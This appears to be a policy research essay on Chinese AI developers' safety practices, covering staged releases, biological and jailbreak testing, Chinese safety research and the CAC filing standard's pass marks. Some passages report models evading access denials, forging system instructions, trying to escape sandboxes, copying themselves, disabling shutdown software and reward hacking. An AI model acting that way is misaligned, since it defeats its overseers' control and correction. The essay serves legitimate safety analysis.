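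Z.ai has given the fullest account of its precautions, for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It said it had added a filter and a system for monitoring the model's reasoning to its own services to catch harmful cyber activity. Neither would protect downloaded copies, so it was relying on extra post-training to make the model refuse harmful requests without refusing legitimate security work. Z.ai first made the model available through its own coding products. It planned to have selected security partners test the model next, then give other developers access, and release the weights last, after finishing its safety tests.

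This appears to be the first time a Chinese developer explicitly staged a release for safety reasons, according to Inferential Gap. But Z.ai indicated that the weights would follow two weeks after launch, which would leave little time to fix anything serious, and it did not say whether it would test versions altered to remove refusals. A month earlier, its co-founder Tang Jie had told staff that the company planned to commit on the order of ten billion, presumably in yuan (about $1.5 billion), to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The Seoul record is a reason to wait for hiring and published research before giving Z.ai much credit for the plan.

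### What silence can show about the cause

Publishing a test result takes almost no skill once a firm has run the test. Z.ai, for example, published GLM-5.3's scores on three cyber benchmarks, including one for finding software flaws, on which the model ranked first. These scores are useful for assessing danger, but they also advertise the model. A firm that publishes hacking scores could publish jailbreak results too, if it had them. So when a developer reports nothing about safety, either it has too little reason to publish or it has not run the test.

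Lack of know-how is a more plausible reason for skipping some tests than others. Measuring how often a model gives in to publicly known jailbreaks is fairly simple, and DeepSeek did it for R1, so it already knew how when it published no safety results with V4. Peer review may explain the difference. The R1 results came with a paper in a scientific journal, whose reviewers can ask for more evidence, while nobody had to approve the V4 report. Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon requires specialists whom a start-up may not employ. A lack of know-how could therefore explain why a firm published no biological tests, but missing jailbreak results mostly point to a lack of incentive.

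Firms may also be testing their models but have good reasons not to publish the results. A bad result could attract a regulator's attention, and Chinese entrepreneurs remember how forcefully the government intervened against large technology companies in 2020 and 2021. Rivals and critics can also cite a bad result. DeepSeek's published jailbreak rate was quoted as evidence that Chinese models are unsafe, while firms that published nothing gave their critics no such figure to quote.

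Foreign sanctions are a third worry. The United States put Z.ai on its Entity List in 2025, which bars American organisations from selling or transferring technology to it. Such listings were among the main grievances that Chinese participants raised at the 2026 World AI Conference, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). A developer could reasonably fear that publishing how well its model assists with cyberattacks would be used to argue for listing it. But Z.ai, which may have less to lose because it is already on the list, has been the most open of these firms about its model's cyber abilities.

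These fears probably account for some of the silence, particularly about dangerous capabilities. They explain much less of the silence about privacy or how often a model refuses harmful requests, because a good score on either would reassure customers and would hardly invite sanctions. Some American developers publish even though they also have rivals and critics. The simpler explanation may be that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, as Asia Society found. SemiAnalysis found no binding Chinese rule that requires developers to publish risk assessments based on what their models can do.

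If firms were testing thoroughly in private, the results should be visible in how their models behave. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried. That is unlikely to be an accident, so Z.ai probably did more work on hijacking than it has published. DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows no such sign of private work, since a jailbreak already in circulation for the previous model also worked on it.

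## The case that Chinese developers lack know-how

Chinese companies have good engineers. The case that they lack know-how is that protecting a model against severe misuse is a different skill from building one, and that most people with that skill work at a few Western laboratories and government institutes. They learned it over several years from biologists, weapons specialists and their own failures, and have published only part of what they know. If this is right, a Chinese company that wanted to match them could not do so just by reading their papers.

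The claim that Chinese developers lack know-how is more often assumed in proposals for technical exchange than argued for directly. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that American and Chinese government experts regularly compare their testing protocols, their red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and their ways of reducing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with neither side giving anything up in return. Such an exchange helps most where the main problem is a lack of know-how. But MacCarthy and Schonander regard the security of open-weight models as a technical problem that nobody has solved, so American experts would have little to teach on that important subject.

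The case is most plausible for biology, where GLM-5.2 did worst relative to American models.

### How a laboratory guards against biological misuse

A leading laboratory begins with threat modelling, which means working out which threats to test for. Biologists and security specialists consider who might attempt an attack, where most of those people would fail today, and whether a model could get them past that point. Companies publish the conclusion, usually as a threshold in a safety framework, such as the ability to meaningfully help a novice. They keep the detailed analysis private because it would show attackers where attempts tend to fail. A Chinese firm can copy the threshold but still has to work out what to test for.

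The laboratory then needs questions that show whether a model has crossed the threshold. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that any developer can use, after filtering out sensitive information. But these questions measure what a model knows, and a knowledgeable model may still be little help with practical work. Testers tend to withhold the questions that come closer to measuring real help, some of which draw on restricted government knowledge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that cooperating on biological and chemical tests could leak information that matters to national security. A good numerical test could also show someone trying to build a dangerous model whether they were making progress.

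Running a test well is a skill too. A model can often do more than its first answer suggests, so testers have to draw out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the simple example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. A team that is bad at this may get a low score and wrongly conclude that its model is harmless. Laboratories have a commercial reason to keep their best techniques private, because they can also make a model better at ordinary work.

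Experts then red-team the model, spending hours or days trying to get dangerous help out of it. Unlike most AI engineers, a virologist can tell whether an alarming answer is correct or leaves out something essential. Companies usually publish a summary and withhold the conversations. They do some of this work with governments. OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI access to non-public prototypes, according to ChinAI's *The Cold Reality for Chinese AI Start-ups*. A company in such an arrangement can learn things about its model that its competitors never hear.

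The laboratory uses what it has learned to train classifiers, the models that do the filtering. Anthropic has published a good deal about how it does this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes writing rules for what a filter should allow and block, using a language model to generate examples, and training the filter on them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A competent Chinese team could follow this method, but it would need biologists to help it distinguish a student's question from an attacker's, and it would have to train its own filters because Anthropic did not release the ones it uses.

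Filters miss some misuse, so laboratories also monitor accounts. They publish reports on some of the users they have banned, but they don't disclose everything about how they detected them, since that would help others evade detection. Several Chinese firms probably need little help with monitoring in general. ByteDance and Tencent run some of the world's largest social platforms and have long looked for prohibited behaviour on them. But they would have to learn to recognise a would-be biological attacker, and nobody has many examples to learn from.

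When misuse gets through, the laboratory has to block the method, search its records for other people who used it, and decide whom to warn. Firms could learn a lot from one another's incidents, but often can't. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. No comprehensive federal law in the United States requires public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have recently disclosed several incidents involving their agents. Z.ai has removed its public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and says it will publish future findings through state databases.

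A newcomer can therefore get a good outline of the process and some usable tools from public sources. Much of the rest is secret but written down, such as question sets, threat models and records of attacks. A laboratory could share these if it wanted to, but not its staff's judgement about how to use them.

### Tacit knowledge and the bomb

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of a dangerous technology that is hard to reproduce from documents. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, draws on interviews with designers from the American weapons laboratories. The basic physics had been public for decades. The designers had powerful computer programs, but the programs simplified what happens in a nuclear explosion, so designers needed judgement to know when to trust them. They developed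 it over years by working beside experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with the results of nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, the skill could disappear, and anyone who wanted it later would have to reinvent part of it.

The history of nuclear weapons gives this some support. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its copy until 1949. In 1947 Britain decided to build a bomb, and it took more than five years to test one, even though several of its scientists had worked on the wartime American project. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, so missing skill doesn't explain all of the delay. Both succeeded, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge is more likely to slow a determined newcomer than to stop one.

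The argument applies much better to biological safeguards than to jailbreaks. A team working on jailbreaks can try thousands of attacks in a day, see which ones succeed, retrain the model and try again. A capable team could teach itself most of what it needs from such quick and cheap feedback, which weapons designers never had. Software can also be copied exactly, so a Chinese laboratory can run the same testing program as a British one.

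No responsible laboratory will test the most important question about biological risk, which is whether a model's advice leads to a working weapon. Testers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as how well novices do on harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. Deciding what those results imply about a real attack takes judgment, and someone who has worked through several such decisions with virologists will probably make better ones than someone who has only read the published summaries.

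People can carry this kind of experience with them, and Chinese researchers often work with American ones. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers in the two countries collaborate more than those of any other pair, and that China has been the most common foreign partner in American AI safety papers since 2017. They also describe Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in China in 1998. A team there introduced deep residual networks, a major advance in machine learning, in 2015, so Chinese researchers have clearly been able to acquire advanced skills through such institutions. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and joint university papers are unlikely to involve a company's private biological tests, so contact is probably weakest in the work that depends most on tacit knowledge.

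### People, money and testers

Chinese developers publish little about how many people work on safety. In October 2026, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, set up a department for alignment (making models act as people intend) and preparedness. Its work includes biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and its head reports directly to the head of Seed. According to press reports summarised in Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, it is the first separate department of this kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory.

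Seed moved its existing Responsible AI team and some of its chatbot staff into the department. It also planned to hire 10 researchers "initially" in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*. The California posts may mean that ByteDance wants people with experience at American laboratories, which would fit the view that such experience is scarce in China. Ten is few for a company of ByteDance's size, but we don't know how many people transferred from other teams. According to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, Seed has also promised the department computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams get, which would let the new staff gain practical experience if Seed keeps its promise.

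Independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, which estimates that Western philanthropists give AI safety $250–600 million a year. Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap because a 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee this system. In the years after the law passed, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their funding from abroad to getting 80–90% at home. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and more than 60% of the Chinese total went to health and education.

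These figures exclude company and government spending on safety, so they don't show how well Alibaba, for example, funds its own team. They matter for know-how because independent groups give people a place to learn. A Western graduate can spend a few years at a non-profit that tests models and then take that experience to a company. ChinaTalk reports that people in China still expect a graduate who cares about AI risk to get a "real" job eventually.

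The Chinese government also has less capacity to test AI models than the British government. CnAISDA, the network behind the revised Chinese pledge, presents itself as China's counterpart to UK AISI, but it mainly represents China abroad. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, while UK AISI had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Several of CnAISDA's members do test models, and some check for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model would give advice on making dangerous chemicals. But Singer and colleagues add that the quality and nature of these tests are sometimes unclear.

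Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the strongest tester among the members. In Asia Society's account of the 2026 World AI Conference, Paul Triolo attributes its skill to its experience building large models. Its researchers have worked with training systems, intermediate versions of models and data on the models' inner workings. They have had to learn how safety training affects a model's other abilities and how test questions can leak into its training data. Triolo argues that outsiders who test only finished models cannot easily gain this expertise.

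His account supports the idea that testing depends on practice, but it also shows that some of the skill already exists in China. The laboratory may have trouble using that skill on other developers' models. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could legally demand an unreleased model from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The laboratory also develops its own models, so a company might not want laboratory staff examining an unreleased product.

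No other Chinese body has a publicly known legal right to test unreleased models for frontier risks. Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator", according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. But the American process is voluntary too, so a legal right to test can't explain why American companies have more experience with government testers. Chinese companies could make similar arrangements with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

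The people in charge of China's technical standards also come mostly from computing and security. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the AI safety group at TC260, the committee that writes technical standards for AI. His vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, an information-security testing centre and CAICT, according to AI Safety in China. The group should be able to judge a test of hacking ability, but none of these bodies specialises in biology, so it would probably need outside help to write a good standard for biological tests.

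### Did the gap come from a lack of money?

The main objection is that China has few safety teams and testers because nobody paid for them, and that companies would acquire the missing know-how if they had a reason to. A ChinaTalk writer who has lived in Beijing met plenty of talented people there who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time, and concludes that the main bottleneck is material. Expertise has appeared where companies had to pay for it. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China that the chatbot won't produce politically prohibited answers. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes the cottage industry of vendors and the more formal safety firms that have grown up around this requirement. No comparable requirement has created a market for biological testing.

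This argument is probably right about the source of much of the gap. It is also right about the simplest safeguards, since DeepSeek did not need expertise in biology to test an old jailbreak on V4 Pro.

But biological know-how takes time to build, even once a company decides to pay for it. ByteDance now has to recruit specialists, write or obtain good test questions, and probably take a model or two through the whole process before its team can judge the results with much confidence. A well-funded organisation can move quickly, as UK AISI did when it passed 100 staff within about two years of its launch. But UK AISI had the unusual advantages of being able to recruit from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and draw on the British government's security expertise. Chinese companies could presumably turn to China's biological-defence specialists, but we don't know whether any company has.

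A year or two seems a reasonable guess for the delay in biology, and is long enough for a developer to release several more models. Outside help could shorten the delay, and would most help a company that has recently decided to take the problem seriously, as ByteDance may have done.

The know-how that Chinese developers are most likely to lack is also among the riskiest to share. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can more easily cooperate on shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems than on testing methods or shared infrastructure. Because a protocol mostly records what both sides already know, sharing it reveals little but also does little to fill a gap in knowledge. Sharing a good test of a model's biological capabilities could improve safety much more, at the risk of revealing much more.

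Testers may be able to share results without sharing the tests. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure testing environments that keep the questions private. Open-weight models make this easier because outside testers can download them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. CAISI could in principle tell Z.ai in detail where the model's biological safeguards failed without revealing the most sensitive questions. Z.ai would still have to work out how to fix the failures, and it could do so only after release unless it shared the model earlier. But it would know which failures to fix, and it could no longer assume that its safeguards were good enough.

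## The case that the knowledge is already in China

By mid-2026, Chinese researchers were publishing 50 to 60 papers a month on the safety of advanced AI. Nathan Labenz, a podcaster who spent two weeks in China that July, reports this figure in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. It comes from a database that Concordia AI keeps alongside its survey *State of AI Safety in China*, whose latest edition came out the same month. Chinese companies that want to make their models safer should therefore have plenty of people to learn from. But most of the papers come from universities, and it is less clear how much of the work reaches the companies that release models.

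### How much research there is

Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that. If Concordia still counts in the same way, output has roughly quadrupled in two years. (Labenz puts the growth since 2023 at more than tenfold, but he starts from a couple of papers a month, and Concordia's own count for most of that year was higher.)

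For the 2024 count, Concordia included only papers that had substantial contributions from Chinese authors and dealt with large models or AI for scientific research. It counted a group as "key" if one of its members was among the last two or three names, usually the senior researchers who guided the work, on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them in universities. Eight had a leader who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a top conference, or who ranked among the most-cited 2% of scientists in the field. These are clearly good researchers, but such honours are weak evidence that they could make a commercial model safe.

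The count of eleven groups overstates how much of this expertise was Chinese. One group was ByteDance's Responsible AI team, which Concordia left off its map of China because researchers based in the United States had done the relevant work. Another belonged to Microsoft Research Asia. Among the Chinese institutions, Shanghai AI Laboratory now accounts for about one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk.

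Labenz also asked AI models, including Claude, how many such papers the English-speaking world produces. Their guesses, from 50 to a few hundred a month, vary too much to show whether China produces nearly as many or far fewer.

Chinese safety research has broadened since 2024, when alignment was the most popular subject and Concordia found very little work on interpretability. By 2026, Labenz pointed to several Chinese interpretability papers. One of them, *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, starts from the concern that a model may comply on the surface while its internal representations remain unaligned.

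### What the researchers have built

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. *Chinese AI*, an earlier episode of Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution, lists it as China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. The laboratory's test report applies the framework, with yellow and red lines in seven areas of risk. The approach closely resembles the Seoul commitments, and the laboratory used British software for its tests.

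The framework was public by October 2025, when Z.ai still had not published the one it had promised at Seoul. By then, at least, Z.ai had a local example to work from. It may still have lacked the specialists to run every test such a framework calls for, but a company can publish its limits and its plan before it has finished building the tests.

The same laboratory gives away testing software. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2026) describes a toolkit with two parts. One part, DeepSafe, tests how a model behaves. A developer lists the model and the tests in one settings file, and the software puts the questions to the model, judges the answers and writes a report. It comes with more than 20 sets of safety tests, including some for frontier risks. It also offers a specialised model for judging answers, trained on 87,000 examples to catch harmful content that a general-purpose model might miss.

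The other part, DeepScan, examines what happens inside the model. One of its tools compares the internal activity that harmful, harmless and borderline requests produce. If the model barely separates harmful requests from harmless ones, its refusals are likely to be unreliable. If it separates them by distorting how it represents borderline requests, it may refuse innocent questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models were less robust when the separation was either too small or too large. An ordinary test can count wrong refusals but can't identify their cause.

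They also tested current models with the toolkit. Adding images to text made every class of model less safe and widened closed models' safety lead over open ones. No model ranked first on all the frontier risks, and Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked last on manipulation.

DeepSight mixes borrowed and local work. It includes HarmBench, a widely used Western set of harmful requests, and runs on standard open-source software for loading models. Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote one of the other main test sets, and DeepSight's developers built most of the tools for looking inside models. A Chinese start-up can download all of this, so it can no longer say it doesn't know how to run a broad set of standard safety tests, though it would still need chips and a few engineers' time.

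Work on agents is also well developed. Another Shanghai AI Laboratory team studied whether agents would copy themselves without being asked, using two scenarios: a sudden surge in demand on the system the agent managed, and a cut to the agent's operating resources. The team scored four steps separately: recognising the need to act, forming the intention to replicate, making the copy, and checking that the copy had achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models showed some tendency towards uncontrolled replication, according to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

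The laboratory and two partners built PACEbench to test how well models carry out cyberattacks, because they thought existing tests were too easy and artificial. It uses networks of several machines, some of which have no weakness to find, and adds real defences. AI Safety in China reported in late 2025 that seven frontier models managed some simple tasks but did much worse on the complex networks, and that none got past the defences. The researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. But the following summer, Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack on a network that nobody was defending.

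The case for missing know-how is strongest in biology, but Chinese universities have done some relevant work there. Researchers at Peking, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities worked with colleagues at Stanford and Princeton on SafeProtein, which tests whether models that design proteins will produce dangerous ones. Their attacks, which used 429 known toxins and viral proteins, succeeded up to 70% of the time. A separate Zhejiang team trained protein models to avoid harmful designs, using a database that links harmful proteins to safe ones. The team reported that the models kept their useful abilities.

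Some people in China understand both AI and dangerous biology. But testing a protein-design model, which is a tool for specialists, doesn't show them how to test whether a chatbot would help a novice through the practical steps of an attack. Nor does it give them the private question sets and threat models that Western laboratories have built for that purpose.

### How Western methods reach China

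Most of the knowledge reaches China through published papers. In July 2026 Labenz attended the opening of an AI safety centre at Tsinghua University, where Chinese researchers showed slides with the logos of Western groups whose earlier work had inspired them. These included UK AISI and METR, an American organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Senior staff at a large Chinese technology company, which Labenz does not name, told him that they had an AI agent read the American debate on AI safety and send them a daily report.

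Knowledge also reaches China through people. One of the Tsinghua centre's five founding board members is a European professor who is moving there. The centre also plans to host foreign researchers and send its students to similar places abroad, such as Constellation in California and the London Initiative for Safe AI. Such contact could pass on some tacit knowledge, though probably not what companies keep private.

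Chinese and American companies have also written standards together. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental body, released two standards for testing the security of generative AI. Employees of the Chinese payments company Ant Group wrote most of one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that helped write or review the two standards.

A developer can also give its model some safety training by accident. If it trains the model on a Western model's answers and leaves the refusals in, the new model learns to refuse similar requests. It doesn't acquire the original's filters and account monitoring, or much resistance to jailbreaks unless the answers happen to include examples of that resistance. The new model could then refuse plain requests but comply with jailbreaks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro behaved this way, but any model with only light safety training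 would too, so we can't tell from its behaviour where its refusals came from.

Chinese and American researchers occasionally develop the same idea. At an event around the 2026 World AI Conference, Labenz saw a Chinese team present a way to isolate dangerous abilities within a model. Many large models consist of sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. If training can confine hazardous knowledge to a few experts, the developer can remove those experts before releasing the weights and keep them for vetted users. The American firms AE Studio and Anthropic published a very similar method that month.

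Labenz thinks the Chinese team developed the method independently, but it could also have built on the underlying technique, which Western researchers published in October 2024. He could not find the Chinese paper online, so outsiders cannot yet check how well the method works. If it works, it would suit companies like Moonshot and Z.ai well, because they could keep releasing weights while withholding the most dangerous abilities.

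### What a repair by outsiders would prove

The strongest direct evidence that a developer did not lack know-how is an outsider fixing its model with few resources. Suppose a university team downloads a model, trains it on a few thousand examples of good refusals, and finds that it resists far more jailbreaks and is still as good at mathematics. The developer has more computing power than the team, the original training data, and access to the published method. If its next model has the same weakness, ignorance of the method can't be the reason.

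The repair has to hold up against jailbreaks, since V4 Pro already refused plain requests. It also has to leave the rest of the model undamaged, or the developer has a good reason to reject it. Finally, it has to work on the full-size product, which a university may not have the chips to retrain.

In Fangcun AI's test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, explicitly telling the model to allow a shutdown eliminated about 19 in 20 of the cases in which it disabled its shutdown software. DeepSeek could add that instruction to its own service at almost no cost, and could train later models to allow shutdown by default.

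The repair is limited because people who run a downloaded copy can leave the instruction out, and because the model doesn't always follow instructions. It ignored one in another of Fangcun's tests. Fangcun also published its result after DeepSeek released the model, so the result can't explain why DeepSeek released it as it was. DeepSeek's next release will be more informative.

Chinese universities have also worked on the much harder problem of stopping people from retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals. A team at South China University of Technology taught models to answer harmful requests with something harmless and irrelevant. For example, a model might explain how to make coffee when asked how to make a bomb. If an attacker then retrains the model to answer harmful requests, the retraining damages its general ability to follow instructions and makes it useless. AI Safety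 in China reports that this method beat other defences on several tests.

A team from Peking and Tsinghua universities tried to erase dangerous knowledge from models. Older methods train a model to suppress what it knows, and retraining can often bring the knowledge back. The new method changes the model's internal representations in a way the team says nobody can reverse, even by retraining. They tested it on hazardous questions from WMDP, the American benchmark, and on making models forget ordinary school science. Claims like this tend to fail once someone tries a better attack, so people who want to break the method need to test it.

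Both papers date from mid-2025, well before the Chinese models that evaluators tested in 2026. Moonshot and Z.ai have since described different precautions: filtered training data, extra post-training, filters and monitoring. That is only weak evidence that they lacked the incentive to try the university methods. Businesses download open-weight models largely because they can adapt them, so a developer would need to be sure that a defence against malicious retraining didn't also ruin a hospital's or a bank's version. Working that out on a very large model would take substantial engineering, which neither paper includes.

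The repair argument is therefore convincing for simple failures, such as a jailbreak already in circulation. It is much weaker for open-weight models that need to withstand deliberate tampering, a problem Western developers have not solved either.

### From the laboratory to the product

Some companies and universities write safety papers together. Alibaba staff worked with Renmin and Zhejiang universities on tracing safety-related features inside models. Researchers from Tencent's WeChat and Peking University studied hidden backdoors in agents. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that Ant Group and Tsinghua produced a security framework for OpenClaw, a popular agent program. The newsletter's selection of mid-2025 papers included none by DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax staff, though it covered only some of those published.

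A shared paper shows that somebody at the company knows a method, but not that the team training the main model uses it. The technical papers that accompany new models are better evidence because they describe what that team did. Colville has gone through those from 2026. They deal at length with one safety problem, reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers intended. In the best-known example, which OpenAI gave in 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race.

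DeepSeek gave the frankest account, reporting that its model found another route to the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early tests. Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably and concluded that some reward hacking is inevitable. In September 2026 another Alibaba team tested whether Qwen3.8 and several American and Chinese rivals would try to leave their sandbox (the closed test environment) to look for answers. GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try, but Qwen3.8 also tried.

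A company that can run this comparison can also measure how often its own models give in to public jailbreaks. The choice of subject also suggests why the companies know so much about reward hacking. A model that cheats in training learns the wrong thing and may crash the computers it is training on, so the failure hurts the developer immediately. When a released model gives a stranger instructions for an attack, the developer may never hear about it. MiniMax, for example, has written openly about its models' reward hacking on mathematical proofs, where cheating makes the product worse, but not about whether the models try to leave their sandboxes.

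This is the best evidence in the section for the view that incentive matters more than know-how. But it may only show that companies are skilled at the problems they encounter. Engineers run into reward hacking every day and learn from it whether or not they have read the literature, while no one encounters biological misuse during ordinary training. Still, which problems companies encounter depends on what they choose to test for.

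A domestic institute, CAICT, has also given Chinese companies detailed criticism. In November 2025 it published the full results behind its risk ratings of coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Against more advanced attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time, according to AI Safety in China. Although Z.ai and DeepSeek had received the same warning and could read the same papers, the following year Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did fairly well on openly malicious cyber requests, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro did badly.

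People at DeepSeek knew about the wider concern. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek, Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and their co-authors raised the possibility of extreme risks from the misuse of open-source models. They urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about their safety measures for frontier systems. DeepSeek then released V4 with no safety results. People who write policy articles seldom train models, so the article doesn't prove that the training team had the necessary skills, but it makes it hard to believe that nobody at the company had thought about the problem.

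Concordia's 2026 survey found that five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation with a model release, as Labenz reports. SemiAnalysis found a much lower share of individual releases with a published evaluation, which is consistent with the survey because a company needs only one evaluation to count among the five. So about half of the leading companies have staff who can run an evaluation and write it up, but they do so for few of their models.

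ByteDance may be the clearest case of a company that had the know-how but did not put it at the centre of its work. Its Responsible AI team was already one of Concordia's key groups in 2024, and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had named one of the team's papers, on removing knowledge from models, among the best safety papers of 2023. ByteDance's Seed unit did not move its Responsible AI team into its new alignment department, close to the top of the unit, until October 2026. If this is the same team, as the name suggests, ByteDance employed recognised safety researchers for about three years before giving them that position. They did their work in the United States, so some of the delay could reflect the difficulty of moving skills between offices, but three years is a long time for such a move.

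Chinese developers can probably already get methods for ordinary refusals, known jailbreaks and standard tests in China, without help from Western laboratories. In the formula for the value of sharing, $p$, the chance that the recipient lacks the technique, is therefore low for these methods, but it is still fairly high for biological testing. It may also be high for adapting university methods to very large models without making the models worse.

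It is harder to establish why companies leave so much of the local research unused. Labenz suspects that some start-ups find it reassuring to be behind. They may reason that if American companies have already released models with similar abilities and nothing terrible has happened, a Chinese model that catches up a year later should do little harm. That reasoning gets weaker as the gap in capability closes and as American companies report more serious incidents. Official testing in China has also had other priorities. CAICT observed in its 2025 report that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with the country's laws, policies and values.

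## What Chinese regulation rewards

To offer a chatbot to the public in China, a company must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). This requirement is probably Chinese developers' strongest legal incentive to work on safety, because a company that fails can't legally launch its product. It is based on the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which focus on prohibited, harmful and politically sensitive content. In Asia Society's account of the 2026 World AI Conference, Kristy Loke notes that China's cabinet told regulators to keep prohibitions narrow and avoid deterring well-meant innovation.

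To complete the filing, a company has to show that its model passes a set of tests. The standards committee TC260 set these out in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but the China Media Project explains that a developer can't legally launch a model until it meets the CAC's standards.

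Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted the national standard. The named drafters include Wu Shaoqing, presumably the DeepSeek employee who co-wrote the *Science* article about extreme risks. We don't know whether he or anyone else proposed tests for those risks.

### What a company has to pass

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or promoting terrorism, pornography or harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are harms to individuals, such as damage to their health, reputation or privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless ones, which matter mainly for sensitive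 services such as medical advice.

The company builds its own banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each other risk. A second bank must have at least 500 questions that the model must refuse. A third must have at least 500 questions that the model must answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political.

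A set of sample questions, sold as a supplement, illustrates what the political categories cover. An organisation that played a key part in drafting the standard helped write the questions. According to the China Media Project, the set treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity.

Suppose a start-up wants to launch a text chatbot in Chinese and English. It checks its training data, tests the model and prepares records for its filing. Its results below are invented, but the sample sizes and pass marks come from the standard.

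| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Start-up's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of prohibited material | 97% |
| Answers to the main bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 92.6% |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 96% |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 3% |

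The start-up passes all four tests, but its model could still have given an unacceptable answer to every question about terrorism, because the pass marks apply to the whole sample rather than to each risk.

If the start-up wrote only the required 50 terrorism questions for its main bank of 2,000, they make up 2.5% of the bank, or about 25 questions in the sample. Suppose the model fails all of these and 5% of the rest. The share of acceptable answers is then

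$$1 - (0.025 + 0.975 \times 0.05) \approx 0.926$$

The same thing can happen in the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions in the bank are about terrorism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model that answers all 12 and refuses everything else scores 96%. A reviewer who read the answers would probably notice the pattern, but the pass marks alone would not stop the launch.

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw answers, before any filter removes the bad ones. This is stricter than testing the finished service, and it gives developers a reason to train political caution into the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model then gets that caution too.

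### What the tests leave out

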